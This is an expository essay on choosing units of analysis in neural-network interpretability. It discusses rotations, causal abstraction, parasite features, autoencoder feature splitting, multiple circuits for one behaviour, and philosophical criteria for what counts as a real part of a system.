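| | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 5 and 10 | 11 and 2 |
| Weights | 2 and 1 | 2 and −1 |
| Contributions to the output | 10 and 10 | 22 and −2 |
| Output | 20 | 20 |
| Output with the first coordinate set to zero | 10 | −2 |

An experimenter can read the rotated coordinates by multiplying the activation by $Q$. To remove the first one, she sets it to zero and multiplies the result by $Q^T$, which gives the activation (−1.6, 1.2). The output is then 2 × (−1.6) + 1.2 = −2, as the rotated description predicts. She can read the rotated coordinates, set them and predict the output from them just as well as with the original ones.

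Not everything about the layer is arbitrary. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a paper about whether computation could be the basis of consciousness, Ma and Kanai (2026) propose that a property belongs to the system itself only if it stays the same when the system's variables are relabelled. A triangle's angles, for example, stay the same when we rotate the axes. In the table, the activation has a length of about 11.2 under both descriptions and makes the same angle with the weights. Under both, only changes along the direction of the weights affect the output. The descriptions differ in how they divide the output into separate contributions, such as 10 and 10 or 22 and −2.

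ReLU breaks the symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose the activation before ReLU is (5, −10). Applying ReLU gives (5, 0), and rotating that with $Q$ gives (3, −4). Rotating first gives (−5, −10), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Among orthogonal matrices, only those that just rearrange the coordinates give the same result in either order for every input. We therefore can't rewrite a ReLU layer in rotated coordinates and keep the same simple form.

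This gives neurons a special status where ReLU acts. The coordinates of the residual stream lack it, because layers read from and write to the stream through matrices, though normalisation in many transformers complicates this slightly. Even after a ReLU, the next step multiplies by a matrix, so the derivation applies again and an experimenter can read and set any direction. A special status in the calculations also doesn't make polysemantic neurons good units for explaining what the network does.

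### Matching any network to any algorithm

Rotations are the simplest way to redescribe a layer. *Causal abstraction*, a theory of when an algorithm correctly describes what a network does, also allows more complicated redescriptions.

Suppose a network is given two pairs of shapes and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers choose a part of the network that might stand for "the left pair matches". They run the network on two matching pairs, but replace the part's value with its value from a run in which the left pair didn't match. If the network uses the algorithm and the part plays this role, the answer should change from "yes" to "no". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such interventions after which the network gives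 the answer expected from the algorithm.

To choose the part, researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns the activation into a new list of coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs and convert the list back into an activation. The parts are sets of neurons if the map leaves the activation unchanged, and directions or groups of directions if the map is a rotation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) explains that an abstraction of the original model also applies to the model when it is redescribed in this way.

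Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task matches almost any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
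- in every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it;
- the network has enough room to fit in the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, each activation identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from it. When researchers swap those values between runs, they get combinations that no real input produces. The map can convert each combination into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

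Sutter and colleagues then trained maps on real networks. On the task with two pairs, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights. They also trained maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the name task from Makelov and colleagues. The flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models. An untrained network can't do the task, so it doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption, and the map must have supplied the ability to do it.

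However, a map that exists in principle may be hard to find. One algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first shape before working out the answer. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every map, probably because even the flexible ones weren't flexible enough. On the name task, maps trained with one set of names also failed on sentences with different names.

### Are linear maps safe?

One answer is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. There is some reason for this, since the next layer usually begins by multiplying by a matrix and can easily read a quantity that lies along a direction. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after training, while the most flexible maps did so throughout training. Sutter and colleagues say that this result might lead one to prefer linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally.

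Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an absurd grammar rule in which a male subject takes a singular verb and a female subject takes a plural one ("the woman are"). A competent language model doesn't follow this rule. But suppose one coordinate, $g$, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. Another coordinate, $n$, controls the verb, which is plural if $n$ is above zero.

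We can also describe the same activation with $u = g$ and $v = n - g$. For a sentence about one man, $g$ and $n$ are both −1, so $u$ is −1 and $v$ is 0. If we patch in $u = 1$ from a sentence about a woman and leave $v$ alone, then $g = 1$ and $n = v + g = 1, so the verb becomes plural. If we patch $g$ instead and leave $n$ alone, the verb stays singular. The coordinates $u$ and $g$ always have the same value, but the effect of changing either one depends on which other coordinate we hold fixed. We therefore can't judge one part of a division without considering the other parts.

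Sutter, Yao and colleagues call $u$ a *parasite feature*. It passes both halves of Craver's test, since it changes with the subject of the sentence and patching it changes the verb. It is a worse unit than a quarter-neuron, which does lie on the path from input to output. It resembles the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues described, except that the network normally uses the direction $n$. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that linear maps can find parasite features whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along one direction and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

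They found the absurd agreement rule in Pythia-1B with a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. With the same kind of map, they found a more believable feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a variable for carrying the one in sums such as 27 + 64. Patching it from a sum with no carry changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the usual algorithm predicts. But when they removed those two dimensions, the model's addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model might have compensated for the loss, as networks sometimes do, but it more likely never used this carry variable.

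### Prediction in new cases

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond to the unrestricted result by distinguishing implementation from explanation. They are willing to say that a network *implements* any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map in principle lets us control the network. But they don't think every implemented algorithm *explains* the network's behaviour. We usually want to understand more than the inputs we have already tested, and a good explanation should help us predict how the network will behave on new ones.

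Suppose a child can do the task with two pairs when the first pair is shapes and the second is faces. If she does this by checking whether each pair matches, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails, we should stop saying that she has a general way of representing sameness. Geiger, Harding and Icard think an algorithm will seldom support such predictions if it is matched to the system through parts foreign to how the system works. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how models handle variants of a task.

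This also counts against quarter-neurons. Someone with the textbook model can predict that blocking sodium channels with a toxin, or removing sodium from the surrounding fluid, will stop the signal. Someone with the quarter-neuron model has to do each experiment to find out whether the second quarter still becomes excited. Both models describe what happens when the second quarter stays at rest, but only the textbook model helps to predict when it will stay at rest.

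Predictive accuracy won't always single out one way to divide a system. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a given network and algorithm generally have more than one alignment map between them, and several maps might predict new cases equally well.

### Weak links between parts

Simon's idea that natural systems are nearly decomposable suggests another condition, which is that a good division should cut through weak interactions. Suppose four variables, A, B, C and D, affect one another. The coupling is 0.9 between A and B, 0.9 between C and D, and 0.05 between every other pair. A division into groups $S$ and $T$ severs a total coupling of

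$$\text{cut}(S, T) = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in T} w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the coupling between variables $i$ and $j$.

| Groups | Couplings severed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; C and D | Four of 0.05 | 0.2 |
| A; B, C and D | One of 0.9 and two of 0.05 | 1.0 |
| A and C; B and D | Two of 0.9 and two of 0.05 | 1.9 |

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a building whose rooms are well insulated from each other but divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take much longer to reach the same temperature as each other. Over a short period, we can study one room and ignore the rest. Over a longer period, we need to know roughly how warm the other rooms are, but not the temperature of each cubicle.

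The total alone doesn't exclude quarter-neurons, because neighbouring quarters interact mainly where they meet, so a crosswise cut severs relatively little. A stricter condition would be that moving a boundary either way must make it worse. The quarter marks of a neuron generally don't meet this condition, since moving a cut slightly along a uniform stretch of nerve fibre severs just as much. In the example with four variables, by contrast, moving B out of its group raises the total from 0.2 to 1.0.

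This condition is difficult to apply because couplings depend on the variables we start from. Suppose the couplings describe a linear system, in which each variable's next value is the sum of the others' current values multiplied by their couplings. If we replace A and B with their sum and difference, and C and D with theirs, scaled so that the change is a rotation, the two sums have a coupling of 0.1 and each difference affects only itself. Grouping the two sums together and leaving each difference on its own severs no coupling, but it cuts across both original pairs. We can rewrite any linear system with symmetric couplings in variables that don't affect one another. Weak links are a useful guide to rooms and organs, where we already have variables to start with, but they are less useful for choosing between rotations of an activation.

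### Sparse and short descriptions

Sparsity does distinguish between rotations. The activations (5, 0) and (0, 5) each use one coordinate, but the matrix $Q$ turns them into (3, −4) and (4, 3). A sparse autoencoder's penalty measures the sum of the absolute values, which rises from 5 to 7 in both cases. But for the activation (5, 10), the sum falls from 15 to 13. The sparsest coordinates therefore depend on which activations the network usually has. Sparsity can also favour a bad division, as when feature absorption produces a latent for words that start with S, except "short".

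Preferring the division with the shortest description doesn't rule out arbitrary slices. *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) starts from the observation that good causal explanations often give only a tiny fraction of the information about an event's causes. A preference for brevity counts against a model that lists every atom in a neuron, but the quarter-neuron model is even shorter than the textbook one. Preferring fewer parts doesn't help much either. As Kalewold points out, it favours a neuron over four quarter-neurons, but also favours a "neuron+" that includes the gap between one neuron and the next, because this leaves fewer parts to mention.

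A better measure counts both the bits needed to state a model and the bits needed to record the facts it fails to predict. Suppose the quarter-neuron model takes 20 bits to state but predicts nothing about the effects of drugs, so the result of each drug experiment takes 1 more bit to record. The textbook model takes 100 bits to state and correctly predicts 98% of the results, and each exception takes 8 bits to record. For 50 experiments, the quarter-neuron model needs 70 bits in total and the textbook model 108. For 200 experiments, they need 220 and 132. The textbook model has the shorter total only if we want to explain enough experiments.

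Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that people and networks both tend to learn compact solutions because these generalise well. If so, a short description is more likely to predict new cases. But a description's length depends on the language we use, since any division looks simple if we have a short name for each part. For a network, we should therefore count the alignment map as part of the description. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that simpler maps became accurate enough as training went on, but they know of no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity.

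### Boundaries that coincide

Wimsatt proposed that a real object tends to have the same boundaries whichever property we look at. For example, colour, hardness and density all change at the surface of a stone. Quarter-neurons do badly by this standard because, although their outer surface is the cell membrane, nothing in particular changes at the cuts between one quarter and the next. The sodium channel does well because the protein that biochemists isolated is the same one that lets sodium through and binds tetrodotoxin.

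Boundaries can be informative even when we are wrong about what a part does. Kalewold gives the example of the ancient physician Galen, who thought the liver was the source of the veins but identified the same organ that we do. Other boundaries are unclear. Myelin covers most of some nerve fibres but leaves gaps, and it's hard to say whether the fibre ends at its own membrane or at the myelin. Wimsatt recognised that boundaries coincide much less in a fruit fly than in a lump of granite, since the fly's organs, cell types and chemical processes cut across one another.

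To test whether the direction that best detects a property in a network also controls the related behaviour, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations around the two-dimensional space that their map had found. For ordinary agreement in number, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Right angles are only a warning sign, though, because two directions can be unrelated without being at right angles.

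We also shouldn't require a part to detect and control the *same* property. A sodium channel responds to voltage and controls the flow of sodium, and it is a good part because a single protein connects the two. The parasite feature for gender also responds to one thing and controls another, but nothing in the network connects them until an experimenter patches it.

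## Is there one correct set of units or several?

Better criteria might exclude every quarter-neuron and parasite feature and still leave more than one way to divide a system. Researchers who study neural networks already use several. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that these researchers apply the word "feature" to neurons, directions, autoencoder latents and the nodes of circuits, and traces this to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Some hope to find the one correct set of units, while others think the best set depends on what we want to do with it, or that several sets are equally real.

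### True units, useful units and real levels

Sharkey and colleagues describe the hope of finding the correct units as carving neural networks at their joints. On this view, training gives a network particular working parts, whether or not anyone has found them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is no other such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones).

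The case for true units is clearest when researchers build artificial activations from features they have chosen, because an autoencoder that returns a different list of features is then wrong. Training could also give a real network a correct list of features, but there would be no record of it. A bad choice of units can also ruin an investigation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that someone who studies single neurons will learn little if the network stores information in subspaces that don't line up with them. It proposes that some units combine an item with its role, so that "dog" as the subject of a sentence would have a different vector from "dog" as the object. A complete list of units would also let a safety researcher rule things out. Without one, she might show that a model has a latent for deception, but not that it has no other way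 of representing deception.

Williams and colleagues defend *explanatory pluralism* and reject the search for one true decomposition. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple activity of one component in an account of how a brain region works, but it is the phenomenon to be explained in an account of the neuron, where the components are ion channels. Biologists also study organs, organisms and ecosystems, and none of these levels is more mechanistic than the others. The most useful level depends on the investigator's purpose, and Williams and colleagues expect the same of neural networks. The best division for controlling a model's output may not be the best for understanding how it generalises or for detecting deception.

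Their view has changed slightly. In the 2025 version, they wrote that we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than how closely it mirrors the network's "real" structure. In a revised version, they reject only the idea of a *unique* "real" structure. A network could then have several real structures, and a decomposition could be useful because it matches one of them.

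Wimsatt believes something close to this about nature in general. He compares the world to a tropical rain forest, in contrast to the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who preferred a desert ontology, a theory of the world with as few kinds of thing as possible. For Wimsatt, molecules, cells and people are all real because we can detect each of them in several independent ways, and none is less real for being made of smaller things. He sees no contradiction in a table being solid to the touch and mostly empty space when probed with a beam of electrons.

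He thinks some ways of dividing a system into levels are better than others. He describes levels as "local maxima of regularity and predictability", meaning that a greater number of simple generalisations hold for things of certain sizes than for things slightly larger or smaller. To show that levels aren't a matter of convention, he considers a tidier scheme in which joining two similar things always creates a new level. It works for the first few divisions of a fertilised egg, which produce two cells, then four, then eight. After that, cells specialise, some die, and the divisions no longer happen at the same time. The number of cells in a large animal is no more likely than chance to be near a power of two, so the scheme picks out groups of cells that have no biological significance.

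Levels also don't always describe how a system is organised. Anatomists, physiologists and geneticists divide the same organism in ways that may overlap without fitting neatly inside one another. Wimsatt calls these divisions *perspectives*. In what he calls a *causal thicket*, the connections are so dense that neither levels nor perspectives capture the organisation. He thinks much of psychology and social science may be like this. Neural networks might also be causal thickets.

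These views lead to different expectations about what better methods will find.

| View | What we should expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| There is one true set of units | Good methods converge on one list, and the units on it stop dividing | Equally good methods keep returning different lists |
| The best units depend on the purpose | Different divisions do best at different tasks | One division does best at every task |
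| There are several real levels | Units of certain sizes pass independent tests, and those in between do worse | Units of every size do equally well, or only one method can find them |

### Feature splitting

Autoencoders of different sizes provide some evidence. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that a small autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits. A larger autoencoder had three instead. One responded to letters in base64 text, one to digits, and one to base64 that encoded ordinary characters. This is *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents in a larger autoencoder replace a broad latent in a smaller one.

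Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem. If there is one true set of units, the small autoencoder may have merged several of them, and splitting should stop once an autoencoder is large enough. A pluralist can say that the two autoencoders differ in level of detail, like a road map and a street map. On Wimsatt's view, "base64" and "digit in base64" could both be real, and we would have to check whether another method, such as a probe, also finds each of them.

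Leask and colleagues tested whether larger autoencoders approach a canonical set of units. They used eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Their first method, *stitching*, inserts a latent from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. The smaller autoencoder's reconstructions improve if the latent adds information it lacked, and get worse if it already had that information, because the same thing is then added twice. For example, if the activation extends 1 unit along some direction and two latents each supply 1 unit, the reconstruction is too long by 1 unit in that direction.

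They found latents of both kinds. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no match in the smallest at the usual similarity threshold of 0.7. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text that activated this latent, the smaller autoencoder's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. So small autoencoders leave out some features, in addition to describing others more coarsely.

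Training a larger autoencoder may not reveal the true units, if there are any, because it may also combine features that a smaller one keeps apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and one for each shape, but a blue square then activates two of them. An autoencoder with nine latents can have one for each combination and activate only one at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty, as absorption did for "short". The nine latents are more specific than the six but add no information.

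To look for such combinations in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-autoencoder*, which rebuilds the decoder directions of another autoencoder instead of a network's activations. This shows whether each latent is a sum of simpler ones. Their meta-autoencoder had 2,304 meta-latents for the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder, and it used about four for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

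Leask and colleagues then gave a language model the descriptions of the meta-latents for one latent and asked it to pick out that latent from five. It was right for 73% of a sample of 1,000 latents, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary autoencoders of about the same size. This suggests that many latents in large autoencoders are combinations of latents from smaller ones, and therefore aren't atomic.

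However, the decomposition is partial, because the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The "Einstein" latent may contain something specific to Einstein that is missing from the sum of its meta-latents. A part also doesn't have to be indivisible to be a good unit. Biologists still treat a sodium channel as a component, even though they can divide it into four domains and each domain into amino acids. Units need to be indivisible only if the goal is to find a canonical set.

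The results also concern autoencoders, not the network itself. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They suggest either looking for them by other methods or choosing the autoencoder size that works best for the task. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* takes the first approach, dividing the network's weights instead of its activations.

Their figures offer little support for Wimsatt's view either. If features came in levels, we might expect autoencoders of a certain size to stand out, but none did. In GPT-2, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and each doubling of the number of latents reduced it a little less than the one before. This is a weak test of whether there are levels, though, because reconstruction error doesn't measure how many reliable generalisations the latents support.

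### Many circuits for one behaviour

A pluralist expects different divisions for different purposes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is a single explanation once the purpose is fixed. They trained small networks on simple logical tasks so that they could list all, or nearly all, of the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

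They first looked for circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any value above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. A description was acceptable only if the later neurons also fit it, but each circuit still had about 536 acceptable descriptions on average, or 45,543 in all.

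Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse", and these algorithms have different intermediate steps. They tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

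The problem of multiple explanations grew with the size of the network. When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Language models are much larger than these networks but also perform many more tasks, so it's hard to guess from these results how many explanations they would have.

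Pluralism doesn't explain this result away, because all the explanations were of the same behaviour, at the same level, and had to meet the same standard. They contradict each other about which neurons produce the behaviour or what those neurons compute. A pluralist can still accept them all if each is good enough for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues discuss this option and compare it with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

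Someone who believes in true units can reply that the tests are too easy to pass. A circuit that computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed may not be the one that computes it in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues agree that the criteria need tightening, and suggest that an explanation should also include a reason for what it omits. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since it seems unreasonable to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

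Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in a real language model. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, and both chose the right name every time. As they found more circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and when they forbade any one of the three, they could still find another good circuit. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways of doing the task, not *the* mechanism.

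One of their own checks makes this conclusion less certain. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though 93% of the second circuit remained and the full circuit can do the task perfectly by itself. Either the few connections the circuits share are disproportionately important, or the second circuit works only when the other connections are inactive. Either way, the second circuit's success in isolation is poor evidence that the intact model uses it as an independent mechanism.

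Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits that look different can carry out the same computation. They studied a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should answer D. They used words of different frequencies and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activity from one kind of word could also replace activity from another.

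Such differences can arise from the extraction method, which removes connections that seem to have little effect on the output. If either of two connections is enough for the task, the method removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. A slight change in the words can reverse the choice. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits repeatedly with words of the same frequency, and those circuits differed too. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

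This helps the search for true units but shifts its target from connections to computations, because the computation stays the same while the connections vary. The results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who deliberately searched for circuits with little in common. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a network contains many connections that can substitute for one another, and that what we find depends on whether the search favours shared connections or avoids them.

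Finding one circuit is not evidence that only one exists. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that the usual procedure averages scores over all the examples of a task and returns a single circuit. If the model handled half the examples one way and half another, the procedure could not show this.

The size of the parts also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and blocks of neurons, with circuits made of single neurons, in five models from three families. The component circuits stay largely the same across examples of a task, but also across different tasks. The neuron circuits are specific to a task but vary between examples. This is roughly what a pluralist would predict, since someone who wants a stable description will prefer components, and someone who wants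 to change one ability without affecting others may prefer neurons. But it could also mean that neither is the right unit.

### Do levels depend on what we want to explain?

Pluralists think our interests determine which level we study. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that, for some mechanists, our interests must also determine what the levels *are*. Its target is Craver, who holds that a part's function depends on the investigator's perspective but also seems to treat levels of mechanism as real. The argument goes as follows:

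1. As with the heart, we have to say what a system does before we can divide it into components.
2. What we take a component to do determines which of its causal interactions belong in the explanation.
3. According to Craver and Bechtel, things that interact causally are at the same level, so these interactions determine the levels.
4. If functions depend on our perspective, the levels do too.

The paper supports this with a case from neuroscience. One neuron can signal to another across a synapse, the gap between them. The two neurons interact, so they are at the same level. But groups of neurons also produce electric fields, which can alter when a single neuron fires, an effect called *ephaptic coupling*. The field depends on the coordinated activity of the whole group, so it is a level above the neurons that produce it. It also acts on a single neuron, so that neuron must be at the same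 level as the field. Suppose neuron 1 signals to neuron 2, and neuron 2 helps to produce a field that acts on neuron 1. The two neurons are at the same level when we explain the signal, but neuron 2 is a level below neuron 1 when we explain the effect of the field.

A realist can reply that relevance is objective once we have fixed the phenomenon. We choose whether to explain the signal or the effect of the field, but we don't choose which neurons, molecules and fields contribute to it. Two phenomena can have different orderings without contradiction, just as a woman can manage a colleague at work and take orders from him in an orchestra. The realist does have to give up a single ordering for the whole system. On the paper's account, much could still be real without one, including the neurons and fields, what acts on what, and what is part of what. One of the paper's two authors accepts that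 levels depend on perspective, while the other hopes to find an account of functions that doesn't depend on it.

The reply works well for the neurons, but it doesn't guarantee a unique set of components. Méloux and colleagues fixed the phenomenon and still found thousands of explanations. Each of their 85 circuits objectively computes XOR, but this doesn't tell us which one to prefer. We could describe the phenomenon in more detail by requiring a circuit to reproduce the network's exact output, its mistakes and its response to damage. That would probably exclude many circuits, though nobody has shown that it would leave only one.

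We also have to say what we compare the part's normal activity with. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) takes groups of neurons of the kind researchers report as responsible for a model's answers, and tests every subset of each group in models from three families. Setting the neurons to zero led to completely different verdicts from replacing their values with those from other inputs. The same thing happened with unit $b$ in the toy network that replies in French or English, and both verdicts were true.

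## How can a candidate unit in a neural network be tested?

Craver's list doesn't specify which experiments a researcher should run on a promising head or latent. Several authors have proposed more detailed methods for neural networks. Some borrow them from biology, and others start by asking what a part represents.

### Strategies from the life sciences

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend studying a complicated network as biologists study an organism. *Decomposition* breaks a capacity down into simpler functions, *localization* assigns each function to a part of the system, and *recomposition* puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the capacity.

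The main example is a curve detector that Chris Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's group generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, and used them to sort the neurons into families for lines, curves and so on. They then traced the curve neurons' connections back to the input. The neurons might have learned a few particular curved objects instead of curves in general, so the group tested them with artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. Finally, one of them set the weights of a new network by hand to implement the algorithm they thought they had found, and the new network responded to images much as the original did.

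Recomposition, which isn't on Craver's list, is a demanding test because someone who has misunderstood a step will probably build a copy that behaves differently. But a copy might give the right responses in the wrong way. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore distinguish two standards. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate activations match the model's as well. The second standard excludes a copy that computes the answer differently. It doesn't determine which parts to recognise, though, since a rotated description of a layer describes the same activation.

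*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies the same three strategies to explainable AI and distinguishes two kinds of decomposition. Functional decomposition lists the jobs a system must do, and structural decomposition lists its physical or computational parts. An explanation is complete only when the two lists fit together. This requirement helps anyone who has a list of latents but no account of what the network does with them. It helps less when the lists fit together in too many ways, as they did in Méloux and colleagues' small networks.

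### What does the part represent?

Craver's criteria address whether a part is real, but not what it represents. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions for representation. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

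Harding measures information with probes. Let $Z$ be the property and $h$ the activation. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is our uncertainty about the property before we see the activation and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so it gives a minimum for the information. If a sentence's subject is equally likely to be singular or plural, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activation carries at least 0.8 bits about number.

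To test whether a system uses the information, an experimenter removes it and checks whether the system does its task less well. It is hard to know when the information is gone, because after an edit stops one probe from reading the property, another probe or the rest of the network may still be able to read it. Harding therefore requires the edit to make *every* successful probe less certain, counting only probes that plausibly stand in for how later layers read the activation. If those layers are linear, for example, only linear probes count. Harding leaves open how to list all the plausible probes. The edit must also leave the rest of the activation unchanged, which is hard if the same numbers carry information about several properties.

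The third condition is meant to help explain mistakes. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something inside BERT can represent a noun as a verb. Harding pairs the condition with an intervention called *correct*. The obvious test here is to edit the activation so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun, and see whether BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

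*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that we don't need this condition to decide whether something is a representation, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes. The condition still suggests a good experiment, which is to check whether a part tracks the truth or the model's answer when the model makes a mistake. When the model answers correctly, the two kinds of part look the same.

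Harding's conditions don't help to choose which part of a network to treat as a unit, because the representation is a whole pattern of activations. A layer could meet all three conditions for grammatical number even if nobody knew which directions, heads or neurons in it mattered.

### The unit as a hypothesis

One of Hu and colleagues' principles is to treat the choice of unit as an empirical hypothesis, rather than assume that the behaviour is organised at whatever level the first method gave good results. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the population's activity still supports the computation without it, and one who finds a pattern across the population should check whether a few neurons are enough to produce it.

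Researchers could still use a population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex to decode what an animal's task required after leaving out every neuron that was individually selective for it. Anyone who studied only the selective neurons would have missed this. But this doesn't show that single neurons are always the wrong unit. In 2020, David Bau and colleagues found single units in vision networks that responded to recognisable things and changed the network's behaviour when the researchers manipulated them.

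Another principle is that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. For example, the outcome of patching can change with how they corrupt the input and which score they use. Hu and colleagues also want researchers to reconsider their choice of unit after working out how the parts fit together. Craver's list has no such step, since it covers whether to accept a part but not what to try next. However, Hu and colleagues give no rule for stopping. A researcher can always try another level, and they don't say how much better a new unit must do to replace the old one.

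### A testing procedure

We can combine these proposals with Craver's criteria and the controls that earlier experiments turned out to need. The researcher should first write down the candidate part, the behaviour it is supposed to help explain, the range of inputs, and what the label predicts. Otherwise, she can defend almost any candidate later by changing the claim.

| Criterion | Measurement | Control | Result that counts against the candidate |
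|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Test the label's predictions on new kinds of text and, if the claim covers them, on later versions of the model | A vaguer or narrower label for the same part | The part misses one kind of case every time, or its effects change while its triggers stay the same |
| Robust detectability | Look for the part with a method that is unlikely to repeat the first method's mistakes | The same methods on a network with random weights | The second method misses it, or the random network yields parts that look just as good |
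| Intervenability | Remove, patch or steer the part and measure the effect that the label predicts | Random parts of the same size in the same layers, chosen after an equally long search | The random parts do as well |
| Plausibility | Compare the altered activations, and the neurons that respond to them, with normal ones | Ordinary runs that end in the same answer | The effect depends on activity that ordinary runs never produce |
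| Relevance | Change the part and measure the behaviour, then change the input and measure the part | A behaviour that the part shouldn't affect | Only one of the two changes has an effect, or the part affects every behaviour equally |
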